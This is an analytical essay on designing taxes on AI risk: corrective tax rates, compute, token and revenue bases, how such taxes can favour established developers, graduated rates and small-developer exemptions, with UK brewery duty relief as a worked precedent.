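# Graduated rates, small-developer exemptions and revenue recycling in taxes on AI risk

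## What an AI risk tax is and how it can favour established developers

A corrective tax makes a firm pay for harm that its activity does to other people. Economists call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who made the case for it in 1920 and used factory smoke as an example. A factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the damage the smoke does downwind, so the goods sell too cheaply and the factory produces more goods and smoke than it would if the owner bore the full cost. An AI risk tax applies the same reasoning to AI developers. Some of the harm AI systems may do, from cheaper cyberattacks to a loss of human control over a very capable system, would fall on people who neither built nor bought them. The expected cost to these people is the external harm, and the price of an AI product does not include it.

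Large developers may bear an AI risk tax more easily than new or small ones, in which case the tax protects the companies that are already ahead. There are ways to reduce this advantage, but each is open to the objection that it may help developers who take less care.

### Why the rate should equal the harm from one more unit

Suppose that one more unit of computing power causes $1 of harm to people other than its developer. If the unit would earn the developer 60 cents after costs, the developer buys it without a tax, and society is 40 cents worse off. A tax of $1 a unit stops the purchase. If the unit would earn $1.30, the developer pays the tax and still buys it, which leaves society 30 cents better off. A $2 tax would block that purchase too, and society would lose the 30-cent gain.

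The general rule follows from this. A developer that gains B(q) from q units, after its own costs, keeps buying until the gain from one more unit, B′(q), falls to the tax rate t. Society would want it to stop where B′(q) equals H′(q), the extra harm from one more unit. The two stopping points coincide when t = H′(q). Average harm is the wrong target wherever it differs from this marginal harm: if a thousand units are harmless and the next one does $5 of damage, the average is about half a cent, and a tax of half a cent would deter nobody. (Market power complicates the rule, since a dominant seller may already be selling too little.)

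Nobody knows the marginal harm from AI, H′(q). Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count catastrophic risk among AI's external harms, because private developers capture the gains of frontier work while the danger spreads over society and future generations. They also describe its probability and expected cost as inherently speculative. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, identify a further difficulty by modelling a single developer who is more optimistic about the risks than society is. If the government charges for damage after it happens, the developer expects a small bill and takes too much risk. If it charges in advance for expected damage, it can correct the decision to deploy but may cause too much experimentation beforehand. The regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs, so it cannot calculate the charge that would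 align the developer's choices with society's interests. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose a two-stage approval process, with a controlled test followed by a decision on release. Their model has only one developer, so it does not address competition between large and small firms, but it is a good reason not to expect a tax to be sufficient on its own.

### What to count

The tax base is the quantity that the government taxes. Faivre and Cen want a corrective tax to have a base that is verifiable from records, close to the harm, and possible for the firm to reduce. The main candidates for AI are training compute (the computing work used to build a model), tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), electricity, revenue and profit.

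Training compute is the tax base that most closely tracks the risks created by a dangerous model's existence. Faivre and Cen would place the tax close to production when production itself causes harm that is hard to reverse. But compute is only a rough proxy for capability. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, point out that the base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. A developer who reached the same dangerous capability with half the compute would owe half the tax for the same harm.

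The order in which companies train their models may also matter. A commenter on *Data taxation*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum for slowing AI progress, argued that AI risk differs from carbon emissions in this respect. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one, but the first company to train a new generation of model adds more risk than the companies that follow with similar or weaker models. On that view, a flat rate taxes the leader too little and the followers, which will often be smaller firms, too much. The argument is persuasive for risks that come from advancing the frontier, but weaker for misuse, since a follower with poor safeguards could add as much danger as the leader did.

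A token tax suits harms that grow with use, such as fraud or help with cyberattacks. But it leaves the training of new models largely untaxed, and a token that helps somebody plan an attack is taxed the same as one that corrects a student's spelling. People also disagree about how to count tokens. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, told Bloomberg Government, in *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), that he did not see how a tax authority would identify a single token.

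Electricity is far easier to measure, because utilities already meter it. It tracks the burden on local grids and water supplies reasonably well, but hardly reflects how dangerous a model is. Revenue and profit measure what developers earn, not the harm they risk. A profit tax has a more immediate problem, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax (Ramzanali, 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*). None of these tax bases accounts for how careful a developer is, so two developers with the same compute or the same sales owe the same amount even if one spends heavily on safety and the other spends nothing.

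### What legislators had proposed by late 2026

Very little of the tax debate in the United States concerns catastrophic risk. Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, sorts his 34 options by who pays, from data-centre operators to employers. Their stated purposes are to raise revenue, to make companies pay their share and cover the costs that data centres impose on communities, to discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and to check concentrated power. Gordon and Patel find some legislators who worry about global security, but the aim they hear most plainly is to raise money for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Academic proposals can have the same emphasis. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax to address the economic risks of AI that matches human abilities, and contrasts these with the capability risks that most safety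 research has focused on.

Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes three bills. Representative Greg Casar would tax tokens at a rate linked to the unemployment rate and spend the money on job programmes. Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres of more than 1 megawatt one cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. Senator Bernie Sanders would start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax paid in company stock. A tax rate that follows unemployment has no connection to the harm from one more unit of AI activity, though it may be sensible social policy.

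Gordon and Patel explain why a tax's purpose matters for its design. A tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base and raises little, so high revenue probably means that the tax has not reduced AI use much. Falling revenue can be a sign that a corrective tax is working, because firms may have cut back the harmful activity. But a legislator who needs the money for retraining has good reason to choose a base that does not shrink.

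The most developed federal plan comes from Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee. In August 2026 he released the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*. The proposal would end several tax breaks for new data centres, including the immediate write-off of equipment costs, and would add an excise tax, which is a tax on a specific activity. Data-centre operators would pay a "low single-digit" percentage of their gross receipts (total sales before deducting costs). The staff cite higher energy prices, strained local resources and upheaval at work as reasons for the plan, and Wyden says his priority for the revenue is helping people hurt by AI adoption.

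The proposal would tax operators differently according to their size. Small local operators would owe nothing unless they sold their services to a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run cloud computing at the largest scale. A minimum tax calculated from costs would apply to any business with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, and to any data centre that sells more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. For all but the largest operators, the tax on a data centre would fall by 20 percent if a fifth of its assets by value dated from before 2024. As a side effect, a mid-sized operator with old equipment would pay less than a newcomer of the same size whose equipment was all newer.

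Wyden followed with draft legislative text on 23 October (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). The draft leaves the rate "to be determined" and sets a higher one for data centres that hyperscalers use, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers and will make Wyden chairman of the committee. Mayer Brown's lawyers still thought a stand-alone law unlikely and expected any such tax to be part of a larger bill. *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), from the law firm Akin, suggests that Congress might target the tax breaks first and leave the excise tax for later. As of late November, Congress had enacted none of these plans.

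States have moved further, though with taxes on electricity and property. Virginia's legislators approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. In Wyoming, a committee voted 13 to 1 on 30 November for a higher property tax on data centres of at least one acre, Cowboy State Daily reported in *Wyoming Legislators Advance Bill To Tax Big Data Centers Like Factories* (2026). One member asked whether companies would keep each building under one acre to avoid the tax. The senator who had proposed the one-acre threshold doubted that anyone would bother for a difference of two percentage points in the assessment ratio.

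### How a tax can entrench the incumbent

Here, an incumbent is an established large developer and an entrant is a new or small one. Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that the incumbent gains from the tax rather than from better products. Its simplest cause is the paperwork the tax requires.

Suppose the incumbent uses 1,000 units of compute and the entrant 100. Each unit does $1 of external harm, whoever uses it, and the government charges a flat $1 a unit. Each developer, regardless of size, also spends $20 on registering, keeping records and filing returns.

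| | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Units of compute | 1,000 | 100 |
| External harm | $1,000 | $100 |
| Tax at $1 a unit | $1,000 | $100 |
| Fixed compliance cost | $20 | $20 |
| Total | $1,020 | $120 |
| Cost per unit | $1.02 | $1.20 |

The entrant pays 18 cents a unit more than the established developer only because it spreads the $20 fixed cost over 100 units instead of 1,000. The gap is $20 × (1/100 − 1/1,000), or 18 cents, at any flat rate, so if the government doubled the tax, the two would pay $2.02 and $2.20. At the original rate, each pays $1 in tax on the next unit, which equals the harm that unit does, so the tax gives both the right incentive at the margin. But the fixed cost affects whether the entrant can afford to be in the market at all.

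Faivre and Cen reply that taxes burden small firms less than other regulation does. Rules written specially for AI can force a small firm to hire consultants or build a compliance team from nothing, whereas every firm already files tax returns and can hire an accountant. In the example, cutting the compliance cost from $20 to $5 would shrink the gap to 4.5 cents. This is a good reply, but it compares taxes with other regulation, not with no regulation. The advantage also depends on the tax base. A firm knows its revenue and its electricity bill, but it may need new records to produce a count of training compute or tokens that an auditor would accept, which would remove much of the advantage.

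A tax on AI risk can favour incumbents through financing as well as paperwork. A tax on training compute is due before the model has earned anything. An incumbent can pay it out of current profits, but an entrant has to raise the money from investors who want a return. If a year passes between training and sales, and money costs the entrant 15 percent and the incumbent 5 percent, a $1 tax costs them $1.15 and $1.05 respectively, before any compliance cost. This gap, unlike the one in the table, grows with the tax rate. Ramzanali contrasts the unprofitable OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which make large profits from selling AI infrastructure and from products that distribute AI. A large developer can therefore face the same disadvantage as a small entrant, since OpenAI would also have to pay the tax with outside money.

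A tax on gross receipts falls hardest on firms with thin margins. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026), in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, calculate that a 4 percent tax on receipts can amount to 40 percent of a firm's net income, or even 200 percent, depending on its expenses. On $100 of sales, the $4 tax is 40 percent of income for a firm that keeps $10 and twice the income of a firm that keeps $2. The three work at the Tax Foundation, which opposes the Wyden plan, but the calculation does not depend on that position. A newcomer that sets low prices to win customers is likely to have thin margins and so lose a larger share of its income to the tax.

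An established developer may also find it easier to pass the tax on to customers. Faivre and Cen note that the firm that pays the tax may not bear its cost, and that how much reaches customers depends on how easily they can switch and on the structure of the market. Higher prices are part of how a corrective tax works, since they reduce demand for the harmful activity, but they can still favour the incumbent. If its customers have built products around its models, it can raise its price by $1.02 a unit and lose few of them. An entrant that has to match that price to win business recovers $1.02 of its $1.20 tax per unit and loses $18 on its 100 units.

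Careless drafting can also put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on purchased data-centre time would give large firms a reason to build their own data centres to avoid it, while small developers that rent would keep paying. They would also tax internal use at a per-unit rate, and the Wyden staff's minimum tax on the biggest operators is another way to close this loophole. Most smaller companies take another developer's model and train it a little further for their own purposes. Faivre and Cen also fear that a tax on every kind of training would push these companies towards using models unmodified, which would leave them more dependent on the models' developers.

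Legislators can respond by setting a graduated rate, which rises with the size of the firm or activity, or by exempting developers below some size. They can also return money to developers through credits and rebates, or spend the revenue on public compute, which is computing power that government offers to researchers and small developers free or below the market price. In the example, the entrant's units do the same $1 of harm as the incumbent's, so any relief that cuts the entrant's tax on its next unit below $1 leaves part of that harm untaxed. If smaller developers take less care, the untaxed part is larger.

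## Tax rates that rise with the size of the developer

A government can offset an entrant's higher costs by taxing large developers at a higher rate than small ones. It can design this graduated rate in two ways, which have very different effects on a developer that wants to grow.

### Brackets and whole-base schedules

In a bracketed schedule, the higher rate applies only to the units above a threshold, as in most countries' income taxes. Suppose the government charges 50 cents on each developer's first 100 units of compute and $1 on every unit after that. The entrant, with 100 units, pays $50. The incumbent pays $50 on its first 100 units and $900 on the other 900, or $950 in all. Its marginal rate (the tax on its next unit) is $1, but its average rate (its total tax divided by its units) is 95 cents. With the $20 compliance cost included, the entrant pays 70 cents a unit and the incumbent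 97 cents, whereas under the flat tax the entrant paid 18 cents a unit more than the incumbent.

Both developers pay $50 less than under the flat $1 tax, which saves the entrant 50 cents a unit and the incumbent 5 cents. For any developer above 100 units, the schedule is identical to a flat tax with a $50 credit, so the developer still pays for the full harm of its next unit. A developer below 100 units pays for only half of that harm, so it will buy a unit that earns it 60 cents, which it would not have bought under the flat tax.

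In a whole-base schedule, crossing a step changes the rate on every unit. Suppose the rate is 50 cents a unit for developers with up to 150 units and $1 a unit for anyone larger. A developer with 150 units pays $75. One more unit raises its bill to $151, so the tax on that unit is $76, even though the unit does only $1 of harm. A developer that earns $1.30 a unit before tax keeps $120 at 150 units and would have to grow past 400 units to keep more. The lower rate helps it get started but then gives it a strong reason to stop growing. Developers would have reason to crowd just below the step, which economists call bunching.

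Legislators can avoid the jump by using brackets, but under any schedule with more than one marginal rate, units that do the same harm can carry different taxes. Some activity then moves to the firms that pay less rather than the firms that make the best use of it. California's carbon market exempts facilities that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year. Oumarou (2024), in *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, estimates that ending this exemption would raise productivity by 0.2 percent. The loss is small, but the exempt firms produce only about 1 percent of the emissions.

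### Whether larger developers do more harm per unit

A higher rate on large developers is justified if their units are more dangerous. For example, if the first 100 units of a training run each do 50 cents of harm and every later unit does $1, the bracketed schedule above charges exactly the marginal harm.

A rate that rises with the developer's size makes sense only if the developer's own scale raises the harm per unit of compute. Economists usually recommend a flat carbon tax because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a small factory or a large one, even though the damage per tonne rises with the total amount in the atmosphere. If AI risk depended on the industry's total compute, a flat tax would make sense for the same reason. The argument for graduated rates is that capability comes from individual training runs, so one model trained with 1,000 units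 of compute is more dangerous than ten models trained with 100 units each. This is plausible, but it supports a rate that rises with the size of the run, not the size of the company. An incumbent that does ten routine runs of 100 units should pay the low rate on all of them, and a start-up that puts all its money into one very large run should pay the high rate on most of it. A schedule based on company size would tax the incumbent too much and the start-up too little.

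*Data taxation*, the 2023 forum proposal by Sammet and Wale, would tax individual training runs. The fee is proportional to the number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the bytes of training data. A further factor varies with the type of data, and runs below a threshold are exempt. Their example sets the fee at $1 billion for a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, the figures they give for ChatGPT. By their estimate, that is 200 times what the training run cost. At the same rate, the fee for a small model that detects skin cancer from photographs would be negligible.

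The formula multiplies parameters by data, so a developer that doubles both owes four times as much. The compute needed to train a standard language model also rises roughly with parameters times data. The proposal is therefore close to a flat tax on training compute with an exemption at the bottom, rather than a steeply graduated tax.

Sammet and Wale considered and rejected a steeper schedule, in which the fee would stay negligible for small models and then climb very fast. If the government believed that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) needed a certain number of parameters, it might set the fee at that size to $1 trillion, which nobody can pay. A developer that found a way to build it with half as many parameters would still owe $500 billion under the linear formula, but under a steep enough schedule the fee might shrink by a factor of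 a million, to about $1 million. A steep schedule therefore depends on the government correctly estimating where the danger begins, and better training methods keep moving that point. It also rewards developers for dividing one run into several smaller ones, whereas under the linear formula a developer owes the same total whether it trains on its data in slices or all at once.

The commenter who thought that the leading company adds the most risk suggested a levy on any new model with at least 30 percent of the leading model's parameter count, one that rises the further the model is above that threshold. The numbers were purely illustrative. A threshold that moves with the frontier targets the leaders while protecting entrants better than a fixed one would. A new company would pay little until it caught up, whereas under a fixed schedule it would pay the high rate for reproducing what the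 leaders did years ago.

A moving threshold is harder to administer, because leading developers often keep their parameter counts secret and a smaller model can be more capable than a larger one. The commenter also doubted that a tax was the right tool, since perhaps fewer than five companies at a time have a realistic chance of winning a race to general intelligence, and an international body could instead require permission for the largest training runs. Taxes are most useful when there are too many firms for a regulator to judge one by one. The small number of companies is a good argument for licensing the few runs at the front, but it is less convincing for the runs just behind, where more companies can compete.

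### Why market power points the other way

Market power is a reason to tax large firms less. A dominant seller keeps its price high by selling less than customers would buy at cost. If its product also does harm, the high price already reduces that harm, and a tax equal to the full harm reduces sales too far. According to Simpson's *Optimal Pollution Taxation in a Cournot Duopoly*, James Buchanan made this point about monopolies in 1969 and A. H. Barnett turned it into a formula in 1980. Long and Soubeyran's *Selective Penalization Of Polluters* (2002) extended the analysis to several firms of different sizes.

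To derive the result, suppose that each unit of compute produces one unit of AI service, which does h dollars of harm to outsiders and costs developer i c_i dollars to supply. The price P falls as total sales rise, so P′, the change in price when one more unit is sold, is negative. Developer i sells q_i units, pays a tax of t_i on each, and treats its rivals' sales as fixed, as in Cournot competition.

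When the developer sells another unit it receives P, but it also lowers the price on the q_i units it already sells. It therefore stops expanding when

P + P′q_i − c_i − t_i = 0.

Society would want it to continue until the value of one more unit to a buyer, P, equals the unit's full cost, c_i + h. At that point P − c_i equals h. Putting h into the developer's condition in place of P − c_i gives the efficient tax:

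t_i = h + P′q_i.

Because P′ is negative, the tax is below the harm, and it is lowest for the largest seller. In the running example, the harm h is $1. If each extra unit lowers the price by a twentieth of a cent (P′ = −0.0005), the incumbent, which sells 1,000 units, should pay $1 − $0.50 = $0.50 a unit, and the entrant, which sells 100, should pay $1 − $0.05 = $0.95. The incumbent loses 50 cents on its existing sales whenever it sells another unit, so it already holds back as if it were paying a 50-cent tax, while the entrant loses only 5 cents.

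These rates are almost the reverse of the graduated ones. They also assume that both developers can supply a unit at the same cost, because otherwise P could not equal c_i + h for both. Long and Soubeyran drop this assumption and find that less efficient firms should pay even more relative to efficient ones, although both do the same harm per unit, because the tax then moves production to the firms with lower costs. An AI tax designed this way would make the market more concentrated, creating the entrenchment that graduated rates are supposed to prevent.

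Few economists would write these rates into law. Long and Soubeyran accept that openly charging competitors different rates may be politically impossible, though a government could do something similar by enforcing the rules more strictly against some firms than others. Simpson rules out separate rates, partly because firms would arrange sham transactions to get the lower one. He shows that the best single rate for two unequal firms can be above or below the harm, depending on costs and demand that a regulator can hardly measure. He concludes that a tax equal to the harm may be the best practical rule. He also finds that a higher tax can increase the profits of at most one of the two firms, by raising its rival's costs more than its own. A large developer's support for a heavy AI tax might therefore be a reason to suspect that the tax would hurt its rivals more.

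In Barnett's more general formula, the discount equals the margin between price and cost, multiplied by the output the firm gives up for each unit of harm it avoids. A developer that can reduce harm by testing its models better gives up little output, so its discount should be small and its tax close to the full harm. Better testing does not reduce a tax on compute or tokens, however. A developer can lower that tax only by using less compute or producing fewer tokens, so the argument for a discount applies fully.

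The discount for large developers would be a mistake in at least three situations. The most important is a race, in which developers that fear coming second may buy more compute than they would otherwise want. A lower rate for the leader would then add to spending that is already too high.

A developer may also gain mainly by taking its rivals' customers. Suppose 60 cents of what the incumbent expects to earn from a unit comes from customers another company was already serving equally well. Society gains nothing when they switch, so the tax should be 60 cents higher, at $1.10 instead of $0.50. This argument can apply to entrants too. Long and Soubeyran cite a 1995 result by Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas that the best tax can exceed the harm when firms can enter freely and each has fixed costs, because too many may enter.

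Finally, the difference between the two rates hardly matters if the output is very dangerous. If a unit does $20 of harm instead of $1, the formula gives a tax of $19.50 for the incumbent and $19.95 for the entrant. If the harm is more than any buyer would pay for the unit, the developer should not produce it. *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare* (Goel and Hsieh, 1997) reaches the related conclusion that a corrective tax on a monopoly may still raise welfare if the distortion from market power is small.

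It is unclear whether leading AI developers restrict their output. Several are unprofitable, which would be surprising if they were limiting sales to keep prices high, but they may earn high margins on each sale and lose money on training. The argument about market power also concerns sales, while the argument about frontier risk concerns training. Customers lose when a developer sells too few tokens, but a tax discount on training compute might only pay for a larger model. A government that accepted both arguments could charge a rising rate on the largest training runs and a flat rate on sales, and use competition law against high prices.

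### Small brewers' relief in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has charged small producers a lower rate of a tax on a harmful product for more than twenty years. Small Brewers Relief began in June 2002 to help small breweries compete with large ones, and the government did not claim that their beer was less harmful. HM Treasury's *Small Brewers Relief* (2021), which sets out the formulas, reports that a competition authority had recommended a sliding scale as early as 1989.

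A brewery that made up to 5,000 hectolitres a year (a hectolitre is 100 litres, or 176 pints) paid half the normal duty. Above that, if P is output in hectolitres, it paid a share of the normal duty equal to (P − 2,500)/P. From 30,000 hectolitres a further term gradually withdrew the remaining relief, which ended at 60,000. The table shows what this meant for a brewery with steady output. (The rate for each year depended on the previous year's production, so a growing brewery felt the change with a delay.)

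| Annual output (hectolitres) | Average rate, as share of normal duty | Marginal rate, as share of normal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 7,500 | 67% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 100% |
| 20,000 | 87.5% | 100% |
| 40,000 | 95.8% | 108% |
| Above 60,000 | 100% | 100% |

No brewery's total duty bill jumped when it crossed the 5,000-hectolitre threshold, although brewers and ministers called the threshold a "cliff edge". Breweries producing between 5,000 and 30,000 hectolitres paid the normal rate on all but 2,500 hectolitres, so they all received the same amount of relief in cash. A bracketed schedule that charges half duty on the first 5,000 hectolitres and full duty on the rest gives exactly the same bill. The marginal rate, however, doubled at the threshold. Brackets therefore do not by themselves stop small firms from complaining that the tax penalises growth.

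Some evidence suggests that it did. The Treasury surveyed brewers in 2019 and received 335 valid responses. According to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*, the department concluded that production costs did not differ significantly between breweries making 2,100 to 5,000 hectolitres and those making 5,000 to 10,000, so taxing them very differently discouraged growth. Badenoch, in her *Letter from Exchequer Secretary to the Treasury Kemi Badenoch MP*, told the small brewers' trade body that all the evidence pointed to problems with how the relief tapered off.

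The independent economists Geoff Pugh and David Tyrrall were more cautious in their analysis, which the trade body endorsed and HM Treasury's *Small Brewers Relief Technical consultation response* (2021) reports. Like the Treasury, they found that costs and duty together were higher for breweries just above 5,000 hectolitres than for those just below. But they thought the cost surveys might be too weak to justify a major change, and called the evidence of an unusual number of breweries between 1,000 and 5,000 hectolitres "at best mixed". Even if the number was unusual, they said, that could be the policy working as intended, since it was meant to create a niche for small breweries.

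The sizes of breweries alone can't show whether the taper stopped them from growing. That would require comparing growth rates on either side of the taper, or before and after a change to it. Good Beer Hunting reported that 88 percent of the trade body's members made less than 5,000 hectolitres, and suggested that the relief might be preventing them from growing. But 53 percent made less than 1,000, far from the threshold, and most industries have many small firms and few large ones. The cost evidence establishes that the incentive was badly placed, but it is much less certain how many breweries stayed small because of it.

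The government replaced the scheme on 1 August 2023 with Small Producer Relief, which covers other drinks as well as beer. Brewers Journal (2023) reports that the lowest threshold fell from 5,000 hectolitres to about 2,500 for beer of 4.5 percent strength, with the discount shrinking in tiers above it. The relief now extends to producers of up to 4,500 hectolitres of alcohol a year, according to the UK government's *One month to go until Alcohol Duty system changes*. That equals 100,000 hectolitres of the same beer, up from the old limit of 60,000. The reform spreads the increase in the marginal rate over a wider range but gives mid-sized breweries less help. Most breweries below 5,000 hectolitres had wanted to keep the half rate, and one respondent told the Treasury that lowering the threshold would hurt at least 150 small breweries. Legislators who give small AI developers a lower rate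 should expect similar resistance if they later try to narrow it.

Another problem with the old relief could recur in an AI tax. The relief was a percentage of the duty, so its cash value rose whenever the government raised the duty, even if small brewers' costs had not changed. If an AI tax began at $1 a unit and rose to $5 as the estimated harm grew, a half rate would be worth $2.50 a unit instead of 50 cents. The small developer would avoid paying for five times as much harm per unit, although its compliance costs were the same. The Treasury had proposed converting the relief into a cash amount to prevent this.

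A percentage discount was also worth more on stronger beer, because the duty on it was higher. Some respondents told the Treasury that this had encouraged the high alcohol content of craft beers, while others replied that the average beer was only 4.2 percent alcohol. The new relief sets its limits by the amount of alcohol a producer makes instead of the volume of beer, so a brewery that makes stronger drinks reaches them sooner.

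### Rates that rise with profit

The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a rate based on profit instead of compute or sales. A company with $100 billion of profit might pay 30 percent or more, and a small business 20 percent. The concern is that if AI replaces workers and a few companies collect the profits, governments could lose revenue just when many people need help. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes take 34.9 percent of the cost of employing an average worker, while the average corporate tax rate is 20.2 percent.

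The plan would build on an international agreement that sets a minimum tax of 15 percent for multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million. The Windfall Trust proposes gradually raising this minimum, perhaps to 25 percent, until the largest companies pay more than most countries' ordinary rate. Governments could add their own rate steps for smaller companies. The Trust roughly estimates that the plan would raise at least an additional $400 billion a year. It also acknowledges that companies would have reason to split into smaller entities or move profits abroad, and that the minimum tax is going ahead without American multinationals. The largest American AI developers would therefore escape the tax unless the United States changed its position.

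A profit tax entrenches incumbents much less than a compute tax does, because an entrant without profits has no tax bill to finance. But profit is a poor measure of risk.

If the brackets were based on profit, unprofitable developers would be in the lowest one while they train some of the most capable models in the world. A very profitable retailer would be in the highest, even if it had never trained a model.

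The second reason, which would hold even if every developer were profitable, is that a tax on profit does not change which choice earns the most. Suppose a dangerous training run would bring a developer $10 billion in profit and a safer one $8 billion. At a 30 percent rate, the developer keeps $7 billion or $5.6 billion, so the dangerous run still pays better. The same is true at any rate below 100 percent, including a rate that rises with profit. Economists like taxes on unusually high profits because they distort decisions so little, but a corrective tax has to change decisions to work. A compute tax can do so if the dangerous run uses more compute. If the extra compute cost $3 billion in tax, the developer would choose the safer run.

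A higher top rate could have a modest effect on a race between developers by shrinking the prize for winning. At the rates under discussion, a winner would keep 70 cents of each extra dollar instead of 80. Spending on safety would also lower a developer's tax a little by reducing its profit, but the same spending on advertising would lower it equally. Faivre and Cen identify two other purposes for AI taxes, sharing the gains more widely and paying for regulators. A profit-graduated tax suits both, and a government could use it for them alongside a separate tax on risk.

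## Exempting small developers

An exemption is the simplest graduated rate. Developers below a certain size, the exemption threshold, pay nothing, and larger ones pay the full rate. Unlike a reduced rate such as the 50-cent bracket, an exemption also spares small developers the paperwork. But the government has to decide which developers are small, and companies will adjust their size, or how they report it, once they know the threshold.

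### Which developers count as small

Governments have often measured AI developers by training compute. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion calculations) to identify the general-purpose models that it regulates most heavily, and a 2023 executive order from the Biden administration used 10^26. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue against both thresholds in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. For a tax on risk, though, compute has a clear advantage over revenue because a developer knows before it starts training whether it will cross the threshold, while sales come only after the model exists.

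The main weakness of a compute threshold is that a developer can build a capable model cheaply from somebody else's expensive one. The most common method for small models is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Appenzeller and Perault cite a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training Meta's openly available Llama on reasoning examples from DeepSeek's larger system. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind it at both companies cost nearer $1 billion. A small company that did the same with other companies' models would fall far below any compute threshold, however capable the result.

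Any fixed number of operations also becomes outdated, but people disagree about whether it should rise or fall. Appenzeller and Perault point out that computers get faster, so a threshold that once covered only the largest companies soon covers everyone. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed government approval for any model with more than 1 billion parameters, and two years later there were widely used open models with up to 670 billion. By this reasoning, the threshold should rise. Senator Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would instead require the Treasury to adjust its threshold of 10^25 operations every year for improvements in training methods, so that it stays equivalent to 10^25 operations today. Because better methods get more capability from each operation, this would presumably lower the number. A threshold meant to spare small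 firms should rise as compute gets cheaper, but one meant to catch dangerous models should fall as training becomes more efficient, so a single number cannot serve both purposes for long.

A threshold based on training cost raises a different problem when several companies share the cost of one model. Appenzeller and Perault ask how much the second model cost if one developer spends $40 million on the initial training and another spends $10 million refining the result. They also estimate that as much as 90 percent of the true cost comes before the final run, in experiments, data preparation and failed attempts. They argue that a $100 million threshold would catch many start-ups if regulators counted all of these costs.

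These are good reasons to avoid measuring what a model cost, and a tax can avoid it by charging each developer only for the compute it used itself. One developer then owes tax on its $40 million of computing and the other on its $10 million, and nobody has to divide the cost of the finished model between them. The problem arises in regulation because some company has to be responsible for the model as a whole. A tax on each developer's own compute still has a weakness, since the refined model may be as dangerous as one that cost its developer $50 million.

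Appenzeller and Perault prefer a revenue threshold. A company's accounts already record its revenue, and a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors. A start-up could spend heavily on building a model and remain exempt until its revenue reached the threshold. Both work at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and would benefit if they were exempt. According to the firm's disclaimer, posts on its site give the views of individual staff. The firm's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it may explain why they consider only whether a company can afford to comply.

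Considering a company's ability to pay is reasonable for a rule whose main burden is paperwork, but a corrective tax also has to account for how much harm the company may do. Under a revenue threshold, a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and trained a very capable model, but has not yet sold anything, would be exempt during exactly the period when a tax on training is meant to influence its decisions. Appenzeller and Perault acknowledge that a revenue threshold can also err in the other direction, because AI training is so expensive that a start-up with substantial sales may have little left for compliance. They mention a $550 billion cutoff from a bill about the largest online platforms and a $100 billion revenue threshold from a Texas proposal, and criticise a Colorado proposal's $5 million threshold as too low. A $100 billion threshold would probably exempt OpenAI and Anthropic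 as well as the start-ups.

A revenue threshold is also hard to apply to a large company with a small AI unit. The Sanders bill counts only receipts from AI businesses, so a large retailer with $150 million of AI sales would fall below its $200 million threshold. A company that used its models only to improve its own warehouses or advertising might report almost no AI receipts. Counting the whole company's revenue solves this, but then a large bank that trains one modest model counts as a large developer.

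Research spending is a less common measure of size, though it avoids some of these errors. It would catch the laboratory with no sales, and if most of the cost comes before the final run, an annual research budget is a better guide to a developer's scale than the cost of that run. American companies already separate out research spending to claim a federal tax credit. But research spending includes safety research, so a developer just below the threshold would have a reason to cut its safety team, or at least not to expand it. If the government excluded safety research, developers would have a reason to describe ordinary work as safety research.

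Legislators can combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, and whether a developer must meet both or only one greatly affects who is covered. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would regulate developers rather than tax them. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A "large" frontier developer had more than $500 million. Because a developer must meet both thresholds, a company that had trained a model with ten times as many operations as the threshold but had only $20 million in revenue the year before would not be a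 frontier developer.

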